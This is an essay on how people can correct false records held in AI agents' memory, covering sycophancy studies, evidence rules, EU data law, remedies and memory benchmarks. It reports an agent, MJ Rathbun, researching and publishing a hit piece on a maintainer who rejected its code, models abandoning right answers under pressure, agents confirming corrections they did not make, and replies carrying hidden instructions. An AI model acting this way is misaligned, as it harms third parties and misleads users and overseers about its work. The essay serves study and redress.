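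In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), the same court considered requests based on inaccuracy. The person making the request must provide whatever evidence she can reasonably be expected to find, but she does not have to win a lawsuit first. The search engine does not have to investigate for itself, but if it learns that a court is already considering whether the page is accurate, it must add a warning to the search results. An agent can do more, because it can often look up the facts in seconds.

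### How easily do models give way?

When an agent handles corrections by itself, how it responds depends on how its model reacts to disagreement. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, asked ten leading models questions about pictures and then had a user assert a wrong answer. The models abandoned right answers 6 to 73 percentage points more often than without the assertion.

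Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to pressure least often, but it also corrected the fewest of its own mistakes. Grok 4.6 resisted pressure almost as well and corrected itself considerably more often. A company that chose a model only for its resistance to pressure might therefore get one that also ignores people like Dana. All ten models gave in more often to three invented answers that agreed with each other than to real answers from other models.

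Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested a challenge that gives no reason at all: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Such challenges improve a model's accuracy if

(1 − a)c > ak

where a is the share of its first answers that are right, c is the chance that it corrects a wrong answer, and k is the chance that it abandons a right one. When Qwen3-4B could write a long reply, c was 43% and k was 14%, so challenges helped as long as fewer than 76% of its first answers were right. When Lee cut its replies to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12% of its mistakes. An agent should therefore have room to reason before it decides on a correction.

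Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions. Still, the formula shows why an agent with mostly accurate records can lose more accuracy by accepting people's challenges to them. This risk is smaller if people mainly challenge records that are wrong.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often surround a disagreement with affirming phrases. Dana might then think the agent had accepted her correction when it had changed nothing, so the software should tell her plainly what the record now contains.

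An agent that wrongly accepts a user's claim does more damage if it saves the claim. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two agent frameworks. Users made a claim in one chat, and the agent then answered related questions in a new one. Its answers relied on the claim in 68% of runs where it had saved the claim and 36% of runs where it had not. In 39% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it.

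Some of that difference may arise because agents are more likely to save claims they already accept. But in a test with one model, a strong instruction against saving reduced reliance on the claim to the level of runs with no saved note, which suggests that the notes matter. Newer models relied on the claim much less often. GPT-6-Sol did so in about 13% to 15% of runs, compared with 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5. The claims were mostly opinions and preferences, so the results do not show how often an agent would accept a false claim about a court case.

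### Keeping several conclusions

Most memory software keeps either the old record or the correction. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping both, each with a score for how well the evidence supports it. When the agent retrieves the record, it sees every version and its score.

When new evidence supports a conclusion, its score p rises to

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

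where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as judged by a language model. Suppose "evicted in 2023" starts at 0.8 and the agent finds a second website with a strength of 0.5. The score rises to 0.9. No conclusion can go above 0.99, so the software never treats anything as certain.

To test this, Liao and colleagues found 102 seriously wrong conclusions in the memory of an agent that performs simulated household tasks. In each case, the software ranked the wrong conclusion highly and did not retrieve the right one. The researchers then gave the software a random mix of valid and misleading observations over ten steps. The right conclusion overtook the wrong one nearly twice as often as in a memory that kept only one conclusion, and this took 4.75 steps on average.

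The result supports keeping alternatives, but the scoring rules would need changes before a landlord's agent could use them. The formula treats each observation as separate evidence, so a second website that had bought the same list of evictions would wrongly raise the score. When an observation supports a rival conclusion, the software cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, however high it was, while a new conclusion starts at 0.7 or more. A tenant could therefore overturn a well-supported record of a real eviction just by denying it. Liao and colleagues note that the scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the conclusion is right nine times out of ten.

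### How many accepted corrections are right?

Suppose a landlord's agent checks each correction request, and the check passes 90% of true requests and 20% of false ones. The table shows the results for 100 requests when most are true and when most are false.

| | 70 of 100 are true | 20 of 100 are true |
|---|---|---|
| True requests accepted | 63 | 18 |
| False requests accepted | 6 | 16 |
| True requests refused | 7 | 2 |
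| False requests refused | 24 | 64 |
| Share of accepted requests that are right | 63 of 69 (91%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |

The check is equally good in both columns, but in the second, nearly half of the corrections it lets through are false. In general, the share of accepted requests that are right is

R = ts / (ts + (1 − t)f)

where t is the share of requests that are true, s is the share of true requests that pass and f is the share of false requests that pass.

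Whether R is high enough depends on the stakes. If accepting a true correction does an amount of good B and accepting a false one does an amount of harm H, accepting requests that pass does more good than harm when

R > H / (B + H)

If a false correction does three times as much harm as a true one does good, R has to be above 75%. The landlord could then accept requests that pass in the first column but not in the second.

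A second, independent check with the same pass rates would help in the second column, where about 16 of 19 accepted requests would be true. In the first column, it would refuse about five more false requests but also about six more true ones, so asking everyone for more proof is not always safer.

Real checks can be less accurate than this imaginary one. The check in *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a model rate a new memory five times on how well the available text supports it, and saves the memory only if the average rating is at least 0.7 out of 1. In a test with 50 true and 50 false statements based on real conversations, it accepted only 58% of the true ones and, as the paper's figures imply, about 30% of the false ones. If only 20 of 100 requested corrections were true, about a third of those that passed such a check would be true.

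The test also started with the true facts already in memory. In Dana's case, the memory holds the error, so a check that favours whatever agrees with the memory would tend to reject her correction and keep the false record.

The landlord will rarely know t. He can't estimate it from the share of past requests he refused, because some of those refusals were wrong. It also varies with the kind of request. Thousands of identical letters from a credit repair firm probably contain a higher share of false claims than messages from individual tenants who attach a case number. The agent should use such figures only to decide how carefully to check a request, and should accept or refuse the request based on the evidence about that person.

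### Rules of evidence

The calculation suggests that an agent should ask for more evidence as the harm from a false correction (H) grows. If a user tells her assistant that she now prefers window seats, H is tiny and her word is enough. If someone asks a bank's agent to change the account that receives a customer's salary, H is large and the agent should never act on a message alone.

The kind of evidence should depend on who can know the answer.

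| Disputed record | Who can settle it | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Prefers aisle seats" | The user | Her word, from her own account |
| "Evicted in 2023" | The court | The court register, or an order the agent can check |
| "Owes two months' rent" | Neither side alone | Bank records, or both accounts if the records are unclear |
| "Unreliable tenant" | The landlord, who should give reasons | The facts behind the judgement |

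The speaker's identity matters most in the first row, because the agent has no other evidence. But a user has authority only over her own preferences, not over facts or other people. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right. The agent saved this as a preference and later built it into a decluttering guide for the user's client.

For public facts, the agent should consult a source that the person requesting the correction does not control. If Dana sends a copy of her court order, the agent can use the case number to find the original in the register. This protects the landlord from forgeries and spares Dana an argument about whether her copy is genuine.

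Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested a simple rule for accepting corrections with a very small language model. The software accepts a correction if its confidence in the stored record is below 0.75, or if a separate collection of documents supports the correction. It accepted 15% of false corrections to stored records, but only 44% of true ones. The rule also lets anyone change a record held with confidence below 0.75, even when the documents contradict the new claim.

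Measuring confidence is another problem. In Cochinescu's test, the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer was worse than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers worked somewhat better. A record's sources seem a sounder basis than either. An agent should need much less evidence to change "Evicted in 2023" if the entry has no source than if it is linked to a court judgment.

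Agreement between sources counts as evidence only if the sources are independent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested filters for a memory that several agents share. Some filters treated near-identical reports as one and required at least two independent sources. These filters let in 12% to 31% of false claims but only 5% to 13% of true ones, so they were worse than choosing at random. Many true facts have only one source, and a dismissed court case may well be one.

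A filter based on source type did better, accepting recent claims from authoritative sources if nothing contradicted them. An agent that relied on this memory repeated false claims in 6% to 9% of tests, compared with 22% to 47% for the other filters that still let it answer most questions. But the filter relied on a label for each claim's source type, so it could accept false claims labeled "authoritative". The software should therefore check a document's origin itself instead of relying on what the sender says.

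While the agent is checking, it should mark the record as disputed and stop using it. The risk, as credit washing shows, is that a few weeks without a true but damaging record may be enough for someone to get a loan. The best answer is to check quickly. An eviction case might take a few minutes to look up, and a landlord could reasonably wait that long before signing a lease. If the check takes weeks, the landlord should not be able to refuse Dana because of the disputed record, but a lender might fairly wait before paying out a large loan that depends on the record.

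Changes should also be reversible, since even a good check will sometimes accept a false correction. The software can store the old version without using it, and notify the affected person at an address she gave before the request, so that she finds out if an impersonator or rival has changed her record. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) describes a model trained to keep conflicting evidence when it updates a memory, so that the evidence can be checked later.

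Deletions should also be reversible. ProPublica interviewed Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran whose mortgage history had wrongly disappeared from his credit file. He had been paying the mortgage for ten years, but lenders told him he did not have enough years of credit. If the deletion had been reversible, someone could have restored the missing years.

### People who cannot prove it

The people with the most errors in their records may be the least able to prove them. Someone who has moved often or has a common name is easy to confuse with others. A refugee may have no birth certificate, and someone who fled a violent partner may have left her papers behind. Identity checks can also exclude people. The CFPB now requires anyone creating an online complaint account to verify both an email address and a mobile number, which is difficult for someone without her own phone.

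A record keeper could easily miss this, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the check passes only half of the true requests because the other half come from people without the right documents. If 70 of 100 requests are true, the agent now accepts 35 true requests and 6 false ones, and it refuses 35 people who were telling the truth, up from 7. The landlord may still think the check works well, because about 85% of the accepted corrections are right, down from 91%.

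The objection is strongest against rules that make the affected person gather all the evidence. If the agent looks up the court register itself, Dana needs to provide only the details that identify her case. The agent can also accept several kinds of evidence. A tenant without a passport might confirm who she is through her employer or a support worker, and a former neighbour might confirm that she stayed in her flat after the supposed eviction. Accepting these alternatives would let in some extra false corrections, but that is often acceptable when the agent can undo them.

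If the agent has no source for "evicted in 2023" and finds no such judgment in the register, the landlord should drop the claim without asking Dana for anything. American law similarly requires screening companies to drop disputed entries they cannot verify.

Some true requests will still be refused. A landlord or credit bureau could have people investigate a random sample of refused requests more thoroughly, at its own expense, and compare the results for different groups. This would show whether a check rejects true requests from people who lack the usual documents, which a count of accepted corrections can't show. It would also give the record keeper a better estimate of how many of all requests are true.

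## What can a person do when the agent works for someone else?

Suppose Dana's brother told his AI assistant that he was worried about her, and it recorded "sister evicted in 2023". Dana has no way of knowing the record exists. She has no account with the company that runs the assistant, so she can't open a memory page to look for it. If she asked the company for the record, it could hardly show her the context without revealing what her brother had said in confidence, such as how much money he had lent her.

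Her brother has a good claim to keep that private. People have always written about their relatives in diaries and letters, and few would want the relatives to have a right to read what they wrote. But an assistant, unlike a diary, might repeat the false story that she was evicted the next time he asks it to write to someone about her. The landlord has a weaker claim to secrecy than her brother and far more power to harm her.

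### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who had never used it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the case in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, submitted code that made one operation faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because Matplotlib requires any new code to involve a human who understands the changes. In his second post on The Shamblog, he adds that he had found the improvement himself and set it aside as an exercise for beginners. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

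The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Its log, MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists what it did and the lessons it drew, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent searched GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers work, and found at least seven accepted changes in which Shambaugh had also improved performance. It compared his 25% speed-up with its own 36% and concluded he was a hypocrite. Then it published the post and linked to it from the rejected submission.

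The agent had in effect compiled a dossier on Shambaugh, with several of the faults that other records have. It presented guesses about his motives as facts, claiming that he was insecure and felt threatened, and it ignored the context of his decision. He also says that it "presented hallucinated details as truth".

He replied on GitHub that the post was inappropriate and that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. He published his own account on 12 February. The agent then posted an apology, quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, promising to "do better about reading project policies before contributing", but it did not take the attack down.

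The news site Ars Technica created a second false record when it covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up the quotes. Ars Technica admitted that AI had generated them and retracted the article, and the reporter apologised, as Shambaugh recounts in his third post on The Shamblog. The correction took only days, largely because Shambaugh knew whom to complain to.

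### How much did the agent do by itself?

GitHub's records show that the agent's account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running, but it doesn't rule out that someone was giving it instructions. Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might do this on its own, but pointed out that a person could easily prompt one to.

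The agent's operator came forward after six days but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog quotes the operator's statement. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, supervised it very little, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. One line reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests a missing "not".

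The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It contains a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator does not know when some of the lines appeared. Outsiders cannot check whether the file is genuine.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. These numbers seem reasonable, but some of the evidence that the agent acted on its own comes from the operator, who has a reason to play down any involvement.

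The operator controlled the website in all three cases and could have removed the post at any time, so the answer makes little difference to correcting the post.

### Which remedies did he have?

Shambaugh's main remedy was to reply in public. He says this worked "for now", but he was unusually well prepared. He already knew how such agents behave, had removed his personal information from data brokers, and had hours to spend on a response that same day. Even so, his impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post rather than his. This illustrates the weakness of replying on a different website, where many people who read the accusation will never see the answer.

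He could also appeal to the operator, but he had no address to write to. He published a request for the operator to come forward and suggested that they prove they ran the agent by posting a code on one of its accounts. When the operator finally appeared, he asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. To preserve the evidence, he asked GitHub not to delete the account.

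Suing for defamation would have been harder. American courts can let someone sue an unknown person and then order a website to identify that person. But calling a man insecure is usually a protected opinion, so Shambaugh would have needed to rely on the invented facts. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) describes two suits over false statements by AI in which the plaintiffs, unlike Shambaugh, knew which company to sue. The activist Robby Starbuck sued after a chatbot wrongly linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and settled four months later. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued over a false claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it.

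Defamation also requires someone to communicate the false statement to a third party. The law firm Benesch asks who has published a statement that a chatbot makes only in answer to one user's prompt. Publication is easier to show in Shambaugh's case because the attack was on the open web, although a court would still have to decide how much to blame an operator who had not read it. Benesch's question is a serious obstacle for Dana, whose landlord may be the only person ever to read the dossier.

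None of these remedies would have shown Shambaugh what else the agent had stored about him. He knew about its research because it published a log, and a landlord's agent is unlikely to publish one.

Nobody seems to have counted similar attacks. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database lists six reports about this attack, four of which are Shambaugh's own posts. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents (Matias, 2026).

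### Research on people who are not the user

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on what happens when an assistant built for one user involves other people. They searched five databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026, screened 3,470 records after removing duplicates, and read 237 papers in full. Together with ten papers they found by other means, 58 met their criteria. They identified 118 "risk instances", each a distinct way that involving another person could cause harm.

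They found five pathways by which other people become involved:

- Several people use the same assistant or account.
- One user's assistant contacts other people, or their agents, on the user's behalf.
- Separate users depend on the same hidden storage or software.
- A user's emails, messages or files contain information about someone else.
- A microphone or camera picks up people nearby.

The information about Dana in her brother's assistant is an example of the fourth pathway. An agent with access to messages, calendars and documents can also combine scattered details to infer something sensitive about a person who appears in them. Shambaugh's case is closer to the second pathway, because an agent working for someone else dealt with him directly.

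The researchers recorded 123 cases of people becoming involved, and only eight were of the fourth kind, in which a person appears only in someone else's files. Another 15 involved microphones and cameras, and the other 100 involved people who dealt with an assistant or shared it in some way. These figures reflect what researchers have studied, not how often each problem occurs, but they suggest that the fourth kind has received very little attention.

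Of the 118 risks, 32 had a response that someone had built or tested, 70 had only a proposal, and 16 had neither. The tested measures for giving affected people control mostly limit what an assistant captures. One crops video before uploading it, and others filter out bystanders' voices. None of the tested measures the review describes would let Dana find a record in her brother's assistant and dispute it.

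Of the 58 studies in the review, 38 date from 2026 and 30 were preprints. The review's search did not systematically cover legal cases or industry reports, so it could easily have missed remedies that exist outside academic research.

Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants keep track of which person each piece of information is about, even after summarising it. This would help a provider find what its assistants have recorded about Dana. But they recognise that it would also require storing more identifying information. For example, her brother's assistant may hold a few scattered remarks about a "sister". Linking them all to Dana's full name would let her correct them, but it would also create a dossier on her.

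### The exemption for household use

European data protection law mostly does not cover Dana's brother. The GDPR exempts what an individual does with data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and its preamble gives letters and address books as examples. Dana therefore cannot use the GDPR to make him correct his assistant's notes about her.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a website, because anyone could read the site. In 2014 it ruled against František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public street.

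A 2018 case is closer to agent memory. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, without those people's knowledge, as a memory aid for the next visit. The notes included people's beliefs and family circumstances. The court held that the note-taking was not a household activity, because preaching took the members outside their private lives. It also held that the religious community could be jointly responsible for the notes even if it had never had access to them.

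Her brother could therefore lose the exemption while using the same assistant. If he used the assistant to choose a lodger for his spare room, that would be business use, and if he let it publish a post about Dana, he would be in Lindqvist's position. Rathbun's operator could hardly have relied on the exemption either if the GDPR had applied, though the GDPR also makes allowances for free expression.

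The provider may be answerable even when the user is exempt, because the GDPR, under its preamble, still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. But Dana's right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, including her brother's. The company may also be unable to tell that "sister" means her, and Article 11 does not require it to gather more data just to identify her, although she can offer some. If the company handles the data only on her brother's instructions, it may not count as the controller, but that would be hard to argue if it decides what its assistant remembers and uses the data for its own purposes.

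If a user keeps the agent's memory on his own computer, there may be no company to ask. Rathbun's operator ran OpenClaw on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing.

### Five possible remedies

Two difficult cases help to compare the remedies. In the first, an insurer's AI agent suspects that a customer staged a car crash, and the customer would destroy evidence if she learned of the suspicion. In the second, a man is stalking his former partner and wants to know what her AI assistant has recorded about him. The record might show whether she has kept his messages, spoken to the police or moved house.

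Checking his identity would not help, because he is the person the record describes. It would stop him only if he pretended to be her to get her records from someone else.

| Remedy | Fraud inquiry | Stalker |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a harmful action | Safe only if the insurer can delay it | Could warn him that she is going to the police |
| A contact point for every agent | Safe if replies never confirm that a record exists | Safe if it hides who and where she is |
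| A reply attached to the record | Safe, though the reply may be false | Tells him nothing, but gives him a way to reach her |
| An independent intermediary | Safe | Safe, but an outsider reads her private notes |
| A duty to check with the person described | Reveals the suspicion | Reveals that she is recording what he does |

Advance notice would help Dana most, since she could send the court order before the landlord refused her. American employers already have to give job applicants such notice when they use a consumer report. In a fraud inquiry, the notice can wait. The GDPR excuses organisations from telling people about data obtained elsewhere if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of collecting the data. But the insurer should give notice once it has gathered its evidence and is about to reject the claim, because an innocent customer needs to see the accusation and a guilty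 one can do less damage to the inquiry by then.

The woman's assistant should not have to give notice at all. Courts face the same problem with protective orders, and can often grant a temporary order first and hear the accused later.

Notice can also be used as a threat. Suppose Rathbun had sent Shambaugh a draft and offered not to publish it if he accepted the code. Shambaugh could have corrected the invented details, but the agent would have been blackmailing him. The sender of a notice should therefore ask only whether the claims are true, and set a deadline for answering.

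A contact point requires less from the user, because it gives the other person only an address. It would have helped Shambaugh immediately. Private users could receive messages through a relay run by the provider, much as some companies forward mail to website owners without revealing the owners' identities. But the messages must reach a human. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to answer comments itself, so a complaint sent to the agent might only have produced another blog post.

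The third remedy would let Dana send the landlord a short statement, such as "the court dismissed my 2023 eviction case", with the case number. His software would have to retrieve her statement whenever it retrieved anything about an eviction. She would not see the rest of the dossier, and he would not have to confirm that he had one. This seems the best compromise when the user has good reasons for secrecy.

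The main weakness of a reply is that the person sending it has to guess what the record says. Dana can guess because she knows about the court case, but nobody would think to deny a fraud conviction that had been made up. A stalker could also use replies to fill his victim's assistant with his version of events, or with hidden instructions meant to control it. Private users should be free to reject replies, and the software should never treat a reply as a command.

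An independent intermediary can deal with errors that the person could not have guessed. EU law on police data offers a model. When the police withhold a file, the person can ask the data protection authority to check it. The authority must at least tell her that it has made the necessary checks, but it need not reveal what it found. A similar body could examine the insurer's dossier during the inquiry and ask the customer neutral questions, such as where she was on a certain date, without explaining why.

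This would be slow and expensive, and would probably come too late for a tenant who needs a flat this week. It would also be a serious intrusion into a private person's assistant, which may hold the equivalent of a diary. The intermediary should probably look there only when there is evidence of serious harm, and not because a stalker wants to know what his victim has written.

The last remedy, a duty to check with the person described, sounds the simplest. Before relying on "evicted in 2023", the landlord's agent would email Dana and ask whether it was true. She has already applied for the flat, so the landlord has her email address and she expects to hear from him. This check should be routine for applicants like her, since it takes almost no effort and could catch errors that no other source would reveal.

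A general duty for agents to check their records with the people they mention would be a bad idea. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that agents asking a user's colleagues for information can burden them with extra work, and this duty would spread that burden to everyone an agent mentions. Fraudsters could imitate the agents' messages to collect personal details. Worst of all, a stalker's agent could contact the victim on the grounds that the law required it to confirm her new address.

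The law could fairly require more of landlords, employers and insurers than of private users. It could require them to offer a contact point, accept replies in every case, and give notice before a refusal unless they can show that notice would defeat an inquiry. For private users, the law should probably require no more than a relay run by the provider, unless their agents publish something or act against someone.

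Rathbun's operator could have ignored all five remedies. Shambaugh wants platforms to enforce rules that make agents identifiable and their operators traceable. GitHub, for example, could require a working contact for every agent's account and suspend the account if nobody answered. It could keep the operator's name confidential unless a court ordered disclosure, which would protect people with good reasons for anonymity. An operator could still pass an agent off as a human. A platform can also monitor only what an agent does there, so it could not help Dana with a dossier that never leaves the landlord's computer.

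## How can correction be tested?

Suppose Dana tells her assistant that the court dismissed her eviction case, and it replies that it has corrected the record. A thorough test of that correction would ask several questions:

- Did the assistant report everything it had recorded about her in the first place?
- Does it now give the right answer when someone asks about evictions?
- Do the answers and actions that depend on the record change too, such as what it writes on an application form?
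- Does the correction last for months, even if the assistant reads the old web page again?
- Does it still know unrelated facts, such as her income?
- Would it have refused the same request from someone who really had been evicted?
- If it did not make the change, does it admit that?

No published test seems to cover the whole list. The closest is probably HEAMS, which Goel and colleagues at Mozilla and the research institute Mila released in November 2026.

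### Seeing, changing and deleting records

Goel and colleagues tested the same agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with three existing memory systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG) and their own prototype, MilaMem. They also tested it with the most recent history placed directly in the model's context, and with no memory at all.

Researchers tested whether users can see what an agent holds by loading memories from long conversations and asking 320 questions, each about what was stored on a particular topic. An AI judge marked each answer on whether it was complete, gave sources, separated current facts from outdated ones, and left out anything invented or unrelated.

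The researchers tested changes with 100 simulated histories. In the last session of each, the user changed one fact and asked the agent to forget another. The researchers asked the same questions before and after that session, and counted a success only if both answers were right. Asking beforehand is essential because an agent can pass a deletion question without ever having known the fact. The agent with no memory passed 94 of the 100 deletion questions this way after the session.

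| Memory | Transparency score | Successful deletions | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history in context | 84% | 0% | 0.6% |
| MilaMem | 83% | 47% | 3.0% |
| HippoRAG | 82% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Mem0 | 81% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 66% | 19% | 3.7% |

The transparency scores make the memories look more transparent than they are. An agent with no memory scored 35%, since "I have nothing on that" is sometimes the right answer and an empty memory reveals nothing unrelated. The scores also include partial credit, and the five memories passed every check on only 35% to 58% of the questions. They were especially bad at linking facts to their sources. Letta did this fully in 1 of 67 cases, and the best memory did so in 38. Dana would need that link to find out whether "evicted in 2023" came from a website or from something she said.

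Ordinary memory tests are a poor guide to whether a system deletes information or keeps it private. HippoRAG had the best scores on BEAM, a test of recall from very long conversations, but it carried out none of the requested deletions. When the agent used HippoRAG to write messages, 72% of the messages revealed something the recipient should not have learned.

The zeros for deletion are partly due to how the researchers connected the products, each through an adapter that offered the same few commands. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the adapter left that function out. HippoRAG deletes only text that matches exactly, so a request in everyday language does nothing. The test also didn't include a settings page where users could delete records themselves.

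MilaMem may have had an advantage, because its developers chose its settings while working with the same families of tests. They ran each configuration once and did not check the AI judge's verdicts against people's.

### What the edit score means

The best systems succeeded on only 6 of 164 edit questions. All of these questions are about facts that depend on the one the user changed, rather than the changed fact itself, so the low score doesn't mean that agents fail at nearly all corrections.

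The questions come from *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test. In one example, a user says that she will switch to the fictional drug Thrynexol if she develops high blood pressure, and later mentions that she has it. The right answer to a question about her medication is now Thrynexol, although nobody has said that she switched.

HEAMS also marks an answer wrong if it hedges or gives the old value alongside the new one. This rule makes sense for an agent that can't decide between the two. But it could also fail a good answer to Dana, such as "your record said you were evicted, but the court dismissed the case."

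Requiring a correct answer to the earlier question also lowers the score. MilaMem gave the correct new value for 15% of the edit questions, but most of these answers did not count because it had answered the earlier question incorrectly. Even 15% is low, so the agents do have trouble with dependent facts.

Jung and colleagues found much the same when they tested six memory systems with 100 histories and 684 questions. The systems averaged 3% on dependent updates, and 2% when a change left the dependent fact unknown and the right answer was that it was uncertain. A landlord's agent faces this last situation when it loses its only reason for calling Dana a high-risk tenant. The study only weakly confirms the HEAMS result because it uses the same questions, but MemShift and MemDerive found related weaknesses with other data.

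Most of the systems in MEME had stored both the rule and the change, but their searches failed to find the change or the model did not use it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across all of MEME's tasks when it received only the relevant facts, so the questions were answerable. Having Opus maintain a simple file of notes closed part of the gap, at about 23 times the usual cost. An author checked 144 of the AI judge's verdicts and agreed with 98.6%.

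*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on direct corrections. It presents a test called Bemula, which includes conversations where a user replaces one fact with another. For example, a user who used to like Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants now wants the agent to remember only Italian ones. With the two stronger of three models, every memory system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. The test included only 21 such requests, so the figure is rough.

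This result differs greatly from an edit score below 4%, but the two are compatible. If Dana asked directly, an agent would probably tell her that the court dismissed her case, but it might still ask her for a double deposit.

The systems also tended to keep the old value. When Xie and colleagues probed for it with indirect questions, role play and other methods, no system withheld it more than 30.5% of the time.

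### How much should a deletion remove?

Bemula is mainly a test of forgetting. It has 50 simulated conversations, 135 requests and 1,742 questions. Each conversation has a control copy in which small talk replaces the request. If the agent can answer a question after the control copy but not after the original, the request caused the difference.

To pass, an agent must stop giving the information, withhold it under five kinds of probing, keep three unrelated facts, and still be able to learn similar new ones. No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard is very strict because a single failure fails the whole request. On direct questions alone, success ranged from 7% to 54%.

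Much of the probing took no skill. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 gave away the information almost every time someone asked for it indirectly.

Some systems forgot too much. LangMem deleted a user's street address without being asked. Another model, working from the full transcript, often replied "I don't have that information" to questions about unrelated facts. A test that checked only whether the unwanted fact was gone would have scored both systems well.

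HEAMS, MEME and Bemula report different results for deletion when an agent has the conversation in its context. The success rate was 39% to 45% in MEME and 0% in HEAMS. Different models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Luna scored 27% in Bemula, although that figure includes the easier replacement requests.

The procedure in HEAMS may explain the zero. It stores the agent's answer to the first question, so the memory gains another copy of the fact the user is about to delete. It also handles deletion requests separately from ordinary messages and may not store them, so an agent whose memory has no delete function might have no record of the request. A deletion test should probably use a separate copy of the memory for its first question.

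The test also has to cover the whole agent. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) used three methods to make two small models forget information. When the researchers connected the agent's stored memory, scores on questions about that information rose in five of six cases. A company that removes a false story about Dana from its model should therefore test the model with the memory connected.

Neither Bemula nor HEAMS measures whether an agent falsely claims to have made a change. Bemula's script has the assistant confirm every request, and HEAMS does not score the agent's reply. A tester could easily check for false claims by saving the reply and comparing it with the agent's later answers. Such claims matter in practice because someone who is told that a record has been corrected will probably stop checking it.

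### Acting on a change

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle changes that the user never states outright. In one example, a user cycles to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The test has 400 such scenarios, each with three questions. Here, the first asks whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes that they do, by asking for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for a commuting plan without mentioning bikes or injuries. The best model got 55.2% of the questions right, and the AI judge that graded the answers agreed with people 95.8% of the time.

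Questions that assume the error is true are especially useful for testing corrections. A landlord is less likely to ask "Was Dana evicted?" than "How big a deposit should I ask for, given the eviction?" The agent should respond to the latter by pointing out that there was no eviction.

When Goel and colleagues ran the same scenarios, the agent with recent history in its context scored 70%. They used a newer model, but also asked all three questions in one conversation, whereas Chao and colleagues had asked each separately. A question about whether the user *still* cycles may alert the agent to a possible change before it gets the harder questions. Even so, Letta, HippoRAG and MilaMem did worst on the questions with a false assumption, answering 21% to 43% correctly.

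Few tests track a change for long. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes Memora, a test where information arrives and changes over weeks and months. The strongest systems scored in the low 20s out of 100 over three months. That score covers remembering in general, so it does not show how many corrections stopped having an effect. After a correction, none of these tests seems to show the agent the source of the error again, as would happen if the landlord's agent found the same list of "Evictions" again.

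### Searching for failures

A fixed set of questions can miss a failure that appears only when a question is worded differently. Software engineers often look for such failures by fuzzing, in which a program generates many altered inputs to find which ones trigger them.

*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agent memory. The paper's program, U-Fuzz, starts with a question whose answer depends on the agent's memory. It then changes either the question or the memory, so that any difference in the answer can be traced to that change. The correct result of each change is known in advance. Rewording the question should not affect the answer, but replacing the stored fact should. If the fact is deleted, the agent should no longer use it. Changing an unrelated record should make no difference.

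U-Fuzz keeps the variations that make the memory return something new and alters them further. The researchers tested it on several memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, using conversations from two existing benchmarks. It found more distinct failures than the other search methods they tried with the same number of runs.

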